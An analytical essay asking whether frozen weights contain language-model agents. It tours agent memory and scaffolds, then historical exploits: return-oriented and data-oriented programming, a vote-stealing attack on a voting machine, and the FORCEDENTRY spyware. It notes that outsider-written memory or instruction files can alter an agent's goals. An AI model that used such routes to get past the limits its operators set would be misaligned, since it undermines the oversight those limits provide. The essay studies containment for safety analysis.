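# Fixed Weights and Changeable Inputs: Is the Boundary a Safety Barrier for Language-Model Agents?

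## What is fixed and what can change in a language-model agent

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation of it. A language-model agent combines such a model with ordinary software that gives it a task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web), and feeds the results back in until the output contains a final answer. Coding agents, for example, write and repair software this way.

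Companies normally finish training a model before they release it, and its numerical parameters, the weights, stay fixed from then on. Anyone who wants the agent to behave differently has to work on its changeable inputs, meaning everything else that shapes what it does: instructions, retrieved documents, stored notes, tools and the surrounding software. Some safety arguments rest on the assumption that the fixed weights are a barrier, so that what testers found before release still holds afterwards, and nothing that a user or a stranger types can turn the system into a different one. This is a containment assumption, a statement about what a system cannot do or become on which a safety claim depends. Judging it requires knowing fairly exactly which parts of the agent are fixed and which can change.

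### The parts of an agent

The weights are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed after the model is released. To run the model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses the weights, θ, and the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₜ, to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ). The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Every step uses θ without changing it.

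The context is the text that goes into the calculation. Its maximum length, the context window, covers both the input and the output. Nothing reaches the model unless it is in the context, so software has to add even the previous message in the same conversation again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the history with every request, from the standing instructions to the earlier tool results. Each request is a separate calculation on a growing text, although the user sees one continuing conversation.

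The software that does the resending is the scaffold. Some engineers use that word only for assembling an agent before the first prompt and call the part that runs afterwards the harness, as *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) does, but in looser use "scaffold" covers both. The scaffold's core is a loop. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, structured text that names a tool and its arguments. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

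The model only emits text. A file on disk changes only when the scaffold interprets some of that text as a command and executes it. In the coding agent described in *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), a proposed file change is only part of the model's response until the harness accepts it and passes it on. The scaffold also determines what is dropped from the context. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, which engineers call compaction.

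Persistent memory is text or data that an agent writes in one session and reads in a later one. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists five that have no persistent memory and treat each task as independent of the last, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. OpenHands loads standing project instructions, but the paper classes these as configuration because the agent never writes or updates them. Other agents let the model write its own memory. Gemini CLI has a tool that appends to an instruction file, and Cline has one that creates new rule files.

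### One agent across two sessions

According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. CLAUDE.md files hold instructions written by people, while "auto memory" holds the model's own notes on corrections, preferences and the state of the project.

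Suppose a programmer opens the agent on Monday in a project whose tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same machine, but nobody has written this down. Before the programmer types anything, the scaffold fills the context with the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the project's CLAUDE.md and the opening part of an index file called MEMORY.md, which is still empty. The programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model emits a tool call that runs the tests, and the scaffold adds the errors to the context. The model then emits an edit to the code based on a wrong diagnosis, and the test fails again. The programmer explains that the tests need Redis and asks the agent to remember it. The model emits more tool calls, which undo the edit, start Redis, save a short note and add a line to the index that points to the note. The test passes, and the programmer closes the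 session.

On Tuesday the programmer makes the same kind of request in a new session, and the model's first tool call starts Redis.

| Moment | New text in the context | Lasting change | Same as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, start | System prompt, tool descriptions, CLAUDE.md, empty index | None | Everything |
| Monday, first attempt | The request, the test errors | An edit to a source file | Weights, scaffold, tools, memory |
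| Monday, correction | The programmer's explanation | A note and an index line; the source file goes back to its old form | Weights, scaffold, tools, CLAUDE.md |
| Monday, close | None; the next session will start without this context | None; the note stays on disk | Weights, scaffold, tools, memory |
| Tuesday, start | The same opening text as on Monday, plus the index line | None | Weights, scaffold, tools, memory |
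| Tuesday, request | The request, and the note if the model opens it | Whatever the new task requires | Weights, scaffold, tools |

The agent's weights did not change between Monday morning and Tuesday evening, but someone who watched it work would correctly say that it had learned something.

According to the documentation, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, load at the start. The notes themselves stay on disk until the model opens them, so a note can go unread for weeks and then take effect. CLAUDE.md files are also usually shared along with a project's code. If a colleague had added a line to that file on Monday night, it would have entered Tuesday's context just as the programmer's own note did, even if the programmer had never seen it.

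### Who can write to each part

Five parts of an agent can be updated in ways that last beyond a single step: the weights, the context, the memory banks, the scaffold and the tools. Different parties can update different parts. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator, often also the developer, builds or runs a product on top of the model, and the user gives the agent tasks. An outsider is anyone else whose text or software reaches the agent, such as the writer of a web page, the sender of an email or a contributor to a shared project. The agent can also make updates itself.

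| Part | How long a change lasts | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the next release | Developer; operator or user where the developer allows further training or publishes the weights |
| Context | Until the session ends or compaction removes it | Developer, operator, user, outsider and agent |
| Memory banks | Until someone edits or deletes them | Operator, user and agent; outsider through shared files or through text that the agent copies into its notes |
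| Scaffold | Until the next software update or change of settings | Developer and operator; user through settings; agent if it has write access to the code |
| Tools | Until someone changes or removes them | Developer, operator and user; outsider who runs a connected tool server; agent if it can write tools |

More parties write to the context than to any other part of the agent. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, while software on the user's machine supplies the instructions and the list of tools. Each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates its priority, in descending order from system to developer, user and assistant. Tool results are then added to the same text, so a tool that fetches a web page adds text written by someone the user may not know.

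The agent's own writing matters most in its memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a file-based memory for people who build their own agents, in which the model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Claude Code also accepts organisation-wide instructions that individual users cannot switch off, and it guards one of the routes by which outsiders can change the agent's inputs. Because other people can commit files to a shared project, the user sees an approval dialog the first time a project's instruction file tries to import text from outside the working directory.

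Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing any text. SICA, a research agent that edits its own code, raised its score on SWE-Bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, from 17% to 53% by reworking its scaffold and tools.

Tools come from the widest range of sources. Codex combines its own tools with some from OpenAI's server and others that the user connects. Users usually connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs offer functions to an agent. An MCP server can change its list of tools during a session.

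The changeable inputs include both text that influences the model and code that constrains the agent. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context and does not guarantee that the model will follow it strictly. By contrast, if a rule in the settings blocks a command, the scaffold enforces that rule whatever the model outputs.

### Finite-state machines, Turing machines and the universal machine

The theory of computation has dealt with fixed programs and changing inputs since the 1930s, and three of its ideas are relevant to agents. The simplest is the finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a table of rules that gives the next state for each state and input. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push through it locks it again. The table never changes, but nobody can tell from the table alone whether the turnstile is locked,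 because that depends on what people have done to it. A finite-state machine cannot check whether a text of arbitrary length has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because the count may exceed the machine's number of states.

A language model on its own belongs in this class. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that a model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite-state machine, assuming the software picks each next token by a fixed rule, without chance. A finite vocabulary and a bounded window allow only a finite number of contexts. Each context is a state, and each new token moves the system to the next state. The number of states is finite but very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, there are 100,000 to the power of 200,000 possible full windows, which is a one followed by a million zeros.

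A Turing machine adds the missing storage space in the form of an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the machine also has a finite set of states and a finite table of rules. At every step, the table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters, based on its current state and the symbol under its head. In Alan Turing's 1936 description, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine can do next.

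One of the encyclopedia's examples is a machine that adds. It writes a number n as n + 1 strokes, so to add 3 and 4 it starts with four strokes, a blank and five strokes. The machine erases the first stroke, fills the blank, returns to the left end and erases one more stroke. This leaves eight strokes, which represent 7. The same table of instructions adds any other pair of numbers and does nothing else. Given any finite pattern of strokes, the machine erases at most two and fills at most one gap, so a person who has studied the table knows the machine's limits permanently.

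Turing then showed that a single machine, now called the universal machine, can do the work of all the others. He wrote an ordinary machine's rule table as a string of symbols at the start of the tape. The universal machine looks up each step in this description and carries it out. If the tape describes the adder, the universal machine adds. Changing the description makes it do what another machine would do, while its own rule table stays the same. Someone who had only seen it run the adder's description, even for years, would have learned about the adder but very little about what the universal machine does with a different tape.

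Computer scientists call a system universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation, given the right input and enough storage. The definition concerns what is possible in principle and sets no limit on time or memory. According to the encyclopedia, some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

If an agent's model is a fixed rule and its scaffold lets it read and rewrite storage outside the context window, that storage can serve as a Turing machine's tape. Viriyasuthee proves that such an arrangement can be computationally universal even when the model reads only a bounded amount of text at each step. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) uses the model as a computer's processor. Viriyasuthee's theorem shows that a suitable fixed rule exists, but not that the weights of a given trained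 model implement one.

### The barrier claim

People rarely set out the argument for the barrier in full. A version close to it appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which holds that current safety methods rely completely on the fact that "the evaluated object equals the deployed object". Spelled out as premises, the claim is roughly this:

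Premise 1: The weights determine the agent's behaviour.

Premise 2: The weights do not change while the agent is in use.

Conclusion: The behaviour that testers found before release bounds the behaviour that the agent can show in use.

Premise 2 holds for most deployed models, with some exceptions. For example, Cursor, which sells a coding editor, has updated its Composer model from production data as often as every five hours. But the claim concerns frozen weights, so it is fair to grant the premise.

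Premise 1 is false as it stands, because it leaves out the input. The model's output is a function f(θ, c) of the weights θ and the context c. (Strictly, the function gives a probability for each possible output, and the actual output is drawn at random from that distribution.) Fixing θ fixes how the output depends on c, but the output can still change when c does. For example, if f(θ, c) is θ times c and θ is 3, the output can't be determined without knowing c. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write the output of an AI system as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is an internal state that can include memories and earlier exchanges as well as weights. Even if z never changes, the output still depends on x.

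Freezing the weights fixes how the model responds to every possible input. It therefore fixes the model's reachable behaviour, which is whatever some input that could occur in practice can make the model do. But this doesn't establish that the behaviour testers found will persist, because testers see f(θ, c) only for the contexts they try, and even a trillion test prompts would be a tiny share of the possible ones.

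The conclusion follows from the tests only if the contexts in use are ones the testers tried, or are similar enough for the results to carry over. There can be good evidence for this, since models tend to respond alike to similar inputs, and testing them would be pointless if they didn't. But that evidence comes from studying the inputs and how the model generalises across them, and freezing the weights doesn't provide any of it. We can learn the limits of a device like the adding machine by examining its fixed part, but we learn almost nothing about the limits of a universal machine that way. The barrier claim depends on the unstated assumption that an agent is more like the adding machine.

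### Three guarantees people draw from freezing

In practice "the weights are frozen" stands in for several different assurances, and they do not stand or fall together.

Freezing the weights nearly ensures that the model in use is the one that was tested, provided that the supplier really serves the same weights. Outsiders can seldom check this, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies disclose little about the timing of updates. But people use an agent, which includes more than the model. If the testers used one system prompt and a handful of tools, and the operator then connects a dozen MCP servers, the system differs from the one tested even though the weights are the same. How long a test result stays valid, even for the same weights, depends on what the test covered.

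Another assurance is that the system does not learn or drift. This is confusing when the system is called "frozen", because writers apply the word to different things. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if nothing carries over from one exchange to the next. Other systems in their classification adapt within a session through the context, across sessions through an external store, or through changes to their weights. The first two kinds of adaptation need no change to the weights. The Oxford article excludes memory and document retrieval because they leave the weights unchanged, and in that sense its statement that deployed models do not learn from their users is correct. An agent with a memory file may still behave differently in March than it did in January. The Redis note is a harmless case, but the same mechanism can store text that alters an agent's goals.

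The remaining assurance is that clearing the inputs restores the tested system. This is the best practical argument for keeping the weights fixed. As the Oxford article points out, someone can delete a retrieved document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. If the weights haven't changed, the same context gives the same distribution of outputs as before.

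Clearing everything is difficult. Claude Code stores its auto memory outside the project folder by default, so deleting the project leaves the notes in place, and the routine that removes old session transcripts skips them by design. These notes are plain text that a person can open and read, but the summary that Codex now carries forward after compaction includes an encrypted item, which a user can discard but cannot inspect to find what went wrong. A reset also clears only the agent's own stores. If the agent pushed code to a shared repository while working from a bad note, that code remains after the reset, and the agent may well read it at the start of its next task.

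## How data alone took control of programs that could not be modified

Computer-security engineers once relied on a claim similar to the barrier claim. In the 1990s attackers usually took over a program by inserting their own code, so engineers began to make program code read-only and to stop the processor from running anything stored as data. They reasoned that if nobody could add or change code, nobody could make a program compute anything its programmers had not written. Over the following years researchers showed that people who controlled only the data could often make the unmodified code carry out any computation. In the clearest cases the code did stay fixed, so they are a good test of how much protection comes from fixing part of a system.

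### Read-only code and non-executable data

A running program consists of code, the instructions the processor carries out, and data, the values those instructions work on. Both are numbers in memory. Shacham (2007) writes in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* that an attacker must first divert the program from its normal course and then make it act as the attacker wants.

The traditional way to do the first task is a buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input. If the program doesn't check the input's length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory often includes a return address, which is the location where the processor continues when the current routine finishes. Attackers did the second task by putting their own instructions in the same input and changing the return address to point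 to them.

The defence, called W⊕X for "write xor execute", makes every region of memory either writable or executable, but never both. Input goes into writable memory, so the processor will not run it, and code sits in executable memory, so nothing can overwrite it. Early versions covered only the stack, the region that holds return addresses. The PaX project then extended the rule to all of a program's memory on Linux. Intel and AMD built support for it into their processors, and Microsoft added it to Windows XP as Data Execution Prevention.

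Engineers knew that an attacker could still point the return address at code already in memory, as a programmer known as Solar Designer had suggested in 1997. The usual target was libc, the standard library that nearly every Unix program loads. Shacham writes that people thought the defence worthwhile anyway because they believed that the attacker could call one library function after another but could not branch or loop, and that the library's maintainers could remove the functions attackers found most useful.

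Shacham showed that both reasons were wrong. His technique, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of existing code instead of calling library functions. Each fragment is typically two or three instructions long and ends in a return instruction, which takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it. Whoever controls the stack therefore chooses which fragment runs next. A gadget is a small group of these fragments, with the values they need, that does one job, such as adding two numbers or jumping if a condition holds. Shacham found gadgets for every basic operation, including branches and loops. The addresses on the stack then work as a program, although the processor executes only code that was already there.

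Many of the fragments were instructions that nobody had deliberately written. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors vary in length and have no separators between them. Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" inside "the address". A processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions from the ones the compiler wrote. In one version of the library, Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable sequences. A reviewer who checked what each function in the library could do would not have seen them.

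Such accidents help the attacker but are not essential. In *Return-Oriented Programming* (2012), Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues also built a Turing-complete set of gadgets on Sun's SPARC processors, where all instructions have the same length and start at fixed positions. They call it a "flawed, but pervasive, assumption" that keeping out malicious code also keeps out malicious computation.

They also acknowledge that this matters little on an ordinary computer, because most operating systems let a program change which parts of its memory are executable. An attacker needs only a short chain of existing code to switch the protection off, and can then run injected code as before. Whether the gadgets are Turing-complete makes a practical difference only where nobody can switch the protection off, as on a voting machine, one of their examples.

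### A voting machine with its program in read-only memory

The Sequoia AVC Advantage, a voting machine designed in the early 1980s, is the closest parallel to a model with frozen weights. Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues studied a version of it in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (2009), when New Jersey and Louisiana still used it. Its whole program is stored in read-only memory chips, while votes and other changing data are stored in ordinary memory (RAM). If the processor tries to fetch an instruction from RAM, a circuit on the motherboard interrupts it and the machine halts with an error message. No software can turn this circuit off. Apart from the attack in that paper, the attacks then known to give full control of the machine involved replacing the chips or the processor, or exploited a circuit board that only later models had.

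Without modifying the chips, Checkoway and colleagues searched the machine's lowest-level software for short sequences ending in a return instruction. This software takes up 16 kilobytes, including both code and data, whereas earlier demonstrations had drawn on about a megabyte of code. The researchers selected a Turing-complete set of gadgets from the results by hand and used them to define a simple programming language with 39 instructions. They tested the language by writing a sorting routine, which ran correctly on the real machine.

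They then wrote a program that stole votes and delivered it as data on a memory cartridge. During the election, the machine's own software handled voting as usual. After the polls closed, the researchers' program moved half of one candidate's votes to the other and altered the individual vote records to match. The machine kept no paper record that could have exposed the change, and comparing its chips with the certified originals would have shown no difference.

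The attack required a buffer overflow bug in a little-used function that reads a second type of cartridge, and physical access to an unattended machine on the night before the election. The researchers had no source code or internal documentation, only a few machines that a colleague had bought at a government surplus auction, five of them for $82. The work took less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

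A reset only helps if the attacker's data cannot interfere with it. The researchers' program existed only in RAM, so cutting the power would have ended their control. But the machine's power switch just sends a signal to the software, and their program responded by turning off most of the lights and displays while the machine kept running on its battery. Poll workers the next morning would have thought they were starting a freshly reset machine.

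How much fixed code an attacker needs is an open question. Francillon and Castelluccia had attacked a device with less than 2 kilobytes of usable code and did not build a Turing-complete set of gadgets from it, so a small enough fixed part may limit an attacker. But 16 kilobytes is also tiny by modern software standards, and people would probably have guessed, wrongly, that it was too little. The designers of the AVC Advantage could not have tested for return-oriented programming, because Shacham published it about two decades after they had finished.

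### Attacks that follow the program's own paths

Return-oriented programming makes the processor jump between fragments of a program in an order its programmers never intended. A defence called control-flow integrity works out in advance which jumps the program can legitimately make and blocks all others. Roemer and colleagues argued for its wider use because it comes with a proof that attackers cannot divert the program. Code that is read-only and runs only in legitimate orders might seem to leave an attacker nothing to use.

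An attacker who cannot modify a program's code may still be able to change the values it works on. In one well-known attack on a remote login server, a memory error let the attacker change the variable that records whether the user has given the right password. The server then ran its normal code for logged-in users. Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues call this direct data manipulation in *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches*. It can be devastating, but it depends on finding a value worth changing, and researchers believed that such attacks could do little more than leak or alter a few of these values.

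*Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), by Hu, Shinde and colleagues, showed that attacks on a program's data alone can carry out any computation. These attacks use gadgets, which are short pieces of code on the program's legitimate paths that each read a value from memory, do something with it and write the result back. In the paper's example, a file server handles messages in a loop. One line copies each message's type into a record, and another adds the message's size to a running total. Both lines find their values through pointers, which are memory addresses stored as data. If an overflow lets an attacker change the pointers, the same two lines will copy and add numbers elsewhere in the server's memory.

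The loop is the dispatcher, the code that runs the gadgets repeatedly and lets the attacker choose which of them has an effect in each round. The other gadgets still run, but the attacker points them at unused memory, where they change nothing important.

An attacker who can copy, add and follow pointers inside a dispatcher can carry out any computation. Hu and colleagues prove this by storing a Turing machine's tape and table of rules as data in the server's memory. A fixed sequence of gadgets then performs the machine's steps one after another. The server therefore interprets whatever table the attacker supplies, much as Turing's universal machine interpreted the description on its tape.

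To find out how common the necessary parts are, they examined nine widely used programs with published security flaws.

| What they looked for | Number | How they established it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-oriented gadgets | 7,518 | Automatic analysis of the source code |
| Gadgets within reach of a known flaw | 1,273 | Running the programs with one published flaw each |
| Dispatchers | 5,052, of which 1,443 contained a gadget | Automatic analysis of the source code |
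| Programs with gadgets for every basic operation | 8 of 9 | Automatic analysis of the source code |
| Programs that allow Turing-complete attacks | 2 | Checking by hand |
| Complete attacks | 3 | Construction partly by hand |

The large numbers are counts of candidate gadgets, and an attacker who can reach a gadget cannot necessarily control the values it uses. In the ninth program, the Bitcoin software bitcoind, the published flaw led to no usable gadgets. The fall from eight programs to two offers limited reassurance, because Hu and colleagues checked only a sample of the gadgets by hand and the question stayed open for the other six programs.

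All three complete attacks were on ProFTPD, a file server. One of them read the server's private encryption key. The operating system had placed the key at a random location, but the attack found it by following a chain of eight pointers in the server's memory. Another attack turned the server into a bot that carried out commands sent over the network, and setting this up took more than 700 exchanges. Non-executable data and randomised memory locations were switched on throughout, and neither attack made the server follow a path through its code that its programmers had not provided.

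The remaining attack made the server's read-only code writable. Some system software briefly lifts memory protections when it loads a library, and the attack used that software to change code that was supposed to be fixed. The strength of read-only protection therefore depends on how it is enforced. The voting machine enforced it through wiring, while the server relied on a setting that other software could change, and an attacker with enough control over data could use that software.

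Attacks of this kind are laborious. When Cheng and colleagues reproduced the theft of the key, it triggered the faulty function more than 180 times. In the attacks they surveyed, fitting the gadgets together was still largely manual work, and even with tools that automate part of it, the attacker usually has to find a way in. The attacks also leave traces, because although each jump is legitimate, some jumps occur unusually often or in combinations that normal use doesn't produce. A monitor that compares jumps with normal use might therefore detect an attack that a list of permitted jumps would let through.

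Preventing the memory errors would stop data-oriented programming completely, but in 2016 doing so slowed programs considerably. Hu and colleagues cite one system for complete memory safety that added 116% to running times on average, and they give such overhead as the reason few people used these systems.

### A computer made of image-decoding commands

Criminals and spies have used the same principle in real attacks. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, obtained a copy of FORCEDENTRY, an attack used on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. The attack arrived as a message attachment and worked without the owner touching the phone. Beer and Groß, of Google's security team Project Zero, analyzed it with help from Apple's engineers.

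The attachment was named as an animated GIF but was actually a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a 1990s format for compressing black-and-white scans. A JBIG2 image is a list of drawing commands that the phone's decoder carries out once, in order. To save space, the file stores one copy of each letter shape and corrections for the other occurrences, which the decoder applies by combining small bitmaps with logical operations such as AND and XOR. The format has no scripting language, so someone trying to restrict what strangers could run on a phone would be unlikely to start with it.

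When the decoder added up certain sizes, the total could exceed the largest 32-bit number and wrap round to a small one, so the decoder reserved too little memory. NSO used the resulting overflow to remove the limits of the page on which the decoder draws, which let the drawing commands combine bits far outside the image. The commands could combine bits with AND and XOR, which are enough to build NAND gates, and engineers can make any digital circuit from NAND gates. Using only operations that Apple's decoder supplied, NSO's file laid out a small computer in more than 70,000 commands. The computer had registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator, and it searched the phone's memory and did arithmetic on what it found. Apple repaired the flaw on September 13, 2021.

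This computer could not take over the phone on its own. The decoder ran in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system places on a process, such as which files it may open and which other parts of the system it may contact. Anything the computer produced was a pattern of bits in that process's memory. A faster or larger computer in the same place would have had no more access to the rest of the phone. NSO therefore needed a separate sandbox escape, and Beer and Groß explain in a second analysis that the circuitry's only purpose was to start that escape.

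The sandbox escape was also data, written as expressions in a small query language that Apple's programmers use to filter lists. Since 2007 these expressions had also been able to call almost any function in the system's libraries. The sandbox allowed the decoder's process to send objects to a service outside it that manages the phone's mobile connections. This service accepted many more kinds of object than it needed, and when it unpacked one kind, it evaluated an expression stored inside. The expression ran with the service's permissions and downloaded the next part of the spyware. The escape corrupted no memory. Beer and Groß remark that they could not clearly tell where the features it used ended and the vulnerabilities began.

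FORCEDENTRY shows the difference between computation, the ability to work out what to do, and authority, the set of effects that a system's outputs are permitted to have on the world. Gaining computation did not give NSO authority. On the voting machine, the researchers gained both at once and did not need to escape from anything, because the software's ordinary job was to write vote totals. ProFTPD likewise already had the private key and a network connection.

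Turing-completeness is therefore a poor measure of danger. Changing one variable in a login server takes hardly any computation, but it can give an attacker full control of an account. A universal computer inside a well-isolated image decoder can do little more than waste electricity and corrupt the image.

A sandbox has to be well sealed, however, and the iPhone's was not. Beer and Groß argue that the code someone can reach from inside a sandbox should be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable". Apple's was partly enumerable, since its developers have to list the functions that a service offers to other processes. But the rules about which objects those functions accepted were so loose that nobody could have reviewed all the code they exposed. After the attack, Apple moved the decoding of GIFs into a stricter sandbox and removed many features from its query expressions. A language-model agent's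 tools raise the same issue, because they determine what its text can affect.

### Intended machines and weird machines

These attacks differ widely in detail, but security researchers call what they all build a weird machine. This is the unintended computer that appears when crafted input drives a program into states its designer did not foresee. The reading list *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk in 2009. People used it loosely until Dullien defined it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

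Dullien models the program that the developer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which he calls the intended machine. A finite-state machine can represent any such program because real computers have finite memory. Developers don't have hardware that implements the intended machine, so they write software that imitates it on a general-purpose computer. That computer's memory has far more possible configurations than the intended machine has states.

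Dullien divides the configurations into three groups. Some represent a state of the intended machine. Others are transitory: they occur partway through an intended step and always lead to an intended state, whatever the input. The rest are weird states, which correspond to nothing in the design. A program can enter a weird state because of a programmer's mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program.

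The program has no special rules for weird states, so it keeps applying its normal instructions to configurations they weren't written for. The result is the weird machine, and each further input acts as an instruction to it. In FORCEDENTRY, for example, the weird states began when the page lost its limits. After that, a command meant to touch up a letter combined two bits somewhere in memory.

In Dullien's framework, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. A security property is a statement about what must or must not happen, such as "nobody can read a secret without its password". Dullien prefers this definition to the common practice of showing that an attack is Turing-complete. The examples support this preference, since a weird machine that can do very little computation is still dangerous if it leaks a password. The definition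 also requires defenders to specify what a program is supposed to prevent before anyone can say whether it is exploitable.

A developer thinks of the code and the contents of memory as the program, and of the input as data. An attacker can instead think of the input as the program, which the code then applies to the contents of memory. Dullien points out that the two views are mathematically the same, and that each side uses the word "program" for the part it controls. As long as only intended states are reachable, the attacker's view is harmless, because the input can do only what the design allows.

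Once an attacker can reach a weird state, it is very hard to say what they have gained. The weird machine's instructions arise by accident from how the developer wrote the software, and the attacker has to discover them by experiment. Dullien lists cases in which much of the profession wrongly judged a memory error useless to attackers, including errors in the mail program Sendmail and the Apache web server, and random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. In his view, unexploitable programs are the exception.

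### A small program with a proof

Exceptions exist, and Dullien constructs one. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. If someone sends a stored password, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords and secrets are nonzero 32-bit numbers. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. If a defender stores a secret under a random password, an attacker who exchanges n messages with the server should obtain that secret with probability at most n/2³².

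Dullien writes two versions of this server, both of which implement the same intended machine. One keeps the pairs in a flat array, a row of memory cells with room for 5,000 pairs, and searches it from the beginning each time. The other keeps them in linked lists, in which each record also contains a pointer to the next.

The attacker in his model is unusually strong. Besides sending messages, the attacker may pause the program once, at any moment, flip any one bit in memory outside seven protected cells, and let the program continue.

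One flip is enough to break the linked-list version. It shifts a pointer by one cell, so the program reads a record from the wrong starting point and treats one kind of number as another. A normal request then causes the program to overwrite the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict, and the attacker uses that number to request and get the secret.

For the flat array, Dullien proves that the flip is almost worthless. An inspection of the code shows that it can have only five effects:

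1. It changes a stored password.
2. It changes a stored secret.
3. It turns a password into zero, which empties the slot.
4. It makes two stored passwords identical.
5. It turns a secret into zero.

The first three lead from one intended state to another, and an attacker who cannot flip bits could get the same result by sending ordinary messages. For example, an attacker who knows a password can retrieve the secret and store it again under a slightly different password, while one who doesn't know it gains nothing when it changes into another unknown number.

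The last two effects do produce weird states. From there, the program either stays in a weird state of the same kind or returns to an intended one, and it prints only what an attacker could have made it print without the flip.

Imitating the flip takes at most 10,000 extra messages. The attacker may have to fill as many as 4,999 slots with dummy pairs to reach the right place in the row and then empty them again, which takes 9,998 messages. The flip therefore gives the attacker no more advantage than 10,000 extra guesses at a number with about 4.3 billion possible values, which have roughly two chances in a million of succeeding.

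The proof assumes that the server is secure if nobody tampers with its memory. It covers only one flipped bit, so an attacker who could flip two would require a new proof.

Several features made it possible. Dullien stated exactly what the attacker could change and what counted as a violation. The program is about 45 lines long, short enough for a person to list every effect of a flip and be sure the list is complete. But length alone can't explain why the other version is exploitable, since it is only about 20 lines longer. The most important feature is that no cell in the flat array holds the location of another cell, so one wrong value can't change what all the later values mean, as it can in a linked list. The flat version is slower, though, because it may have to search all 5,000 slots for a single request.

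In both versions, the code did not change during the attack, and the processor never left the program's legitimate paths. An engineer who knew only those two facts could not have told which server was safe. One can prove that a fixed program will never do something, but the proof has to cover the data the program reads and everything an attacker can do to that data.

### Restricting the input

Few programs are small enough for a proof like Dullien's. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research effort to remove whole classes of weird machines by being stricter about input. It starts from the fact that every program that accepts input has to decide which inputs are valid. Programmers often scatter this decision across the code and never write down the rules. The program may then process part of a bad input before a check rejects it, and by that time it may already be in a weird state.

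LangSec researchers recommend treating the valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar, and checking the whole input against that grammar before the rest of the program acts on it. How well this works depends on the grammar. A finite-state machine can check the simplest formats. Formats with nested brackets require a machine with a stack, which is still easy to build correctly. But if the input format is as expressive as a programming language, no checker can decide in every case whether an input is harmless, for the same reason that no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop. Designers should therefore choose the least expressive format that meets their needs. Apple took a step in this direction when it removed abilities from its query expressions.

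The makers of a voting machine can follow this advice because a ballot cartridge needs only a few kinds of record. The makers of a language-model agent mostly can't, because people use such agents in order to write whatever they like. The agent is also at a disadvantage because a language model is supposed to act on what it reads, whereas crafted data could take control of the voting machine, the file server and the image decoder only through a programming error in each.

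## Proofs that a frozen model can carry out any computation

NSO needed a programming error to turn an image decoder into a computer, but a language model can serve as one without any error. Researchers have proved that frozen models can act as universal machines, which means that for any given computation, some input leads the model to carry it out. Fixed weights therefore don't limit what an agent can compute. But the proofs depend on conditions outside the model, and "any computation" covers less than it seems to.

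### A language model as the processor of a small computer

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory without changing the model's weights. The memory is a dictionary that stores text under names, and one entry holds the next instruction. In each cycle, a program outside the model fetches that instruction, fills in the stored values it refers to and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model's reply assigns new values to some of the entries, including the next instruction, and the program saves them in the memory. The cycle repeats until the next instruction is to halt.

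Schuurmans used this arrangement to simulate U15,2, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. The dictionary holds the tape, one entry per square, and a separate prompt for each state. Each prompt specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter, depending on the symbol under the head. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent it all 29, and every reply was correct.

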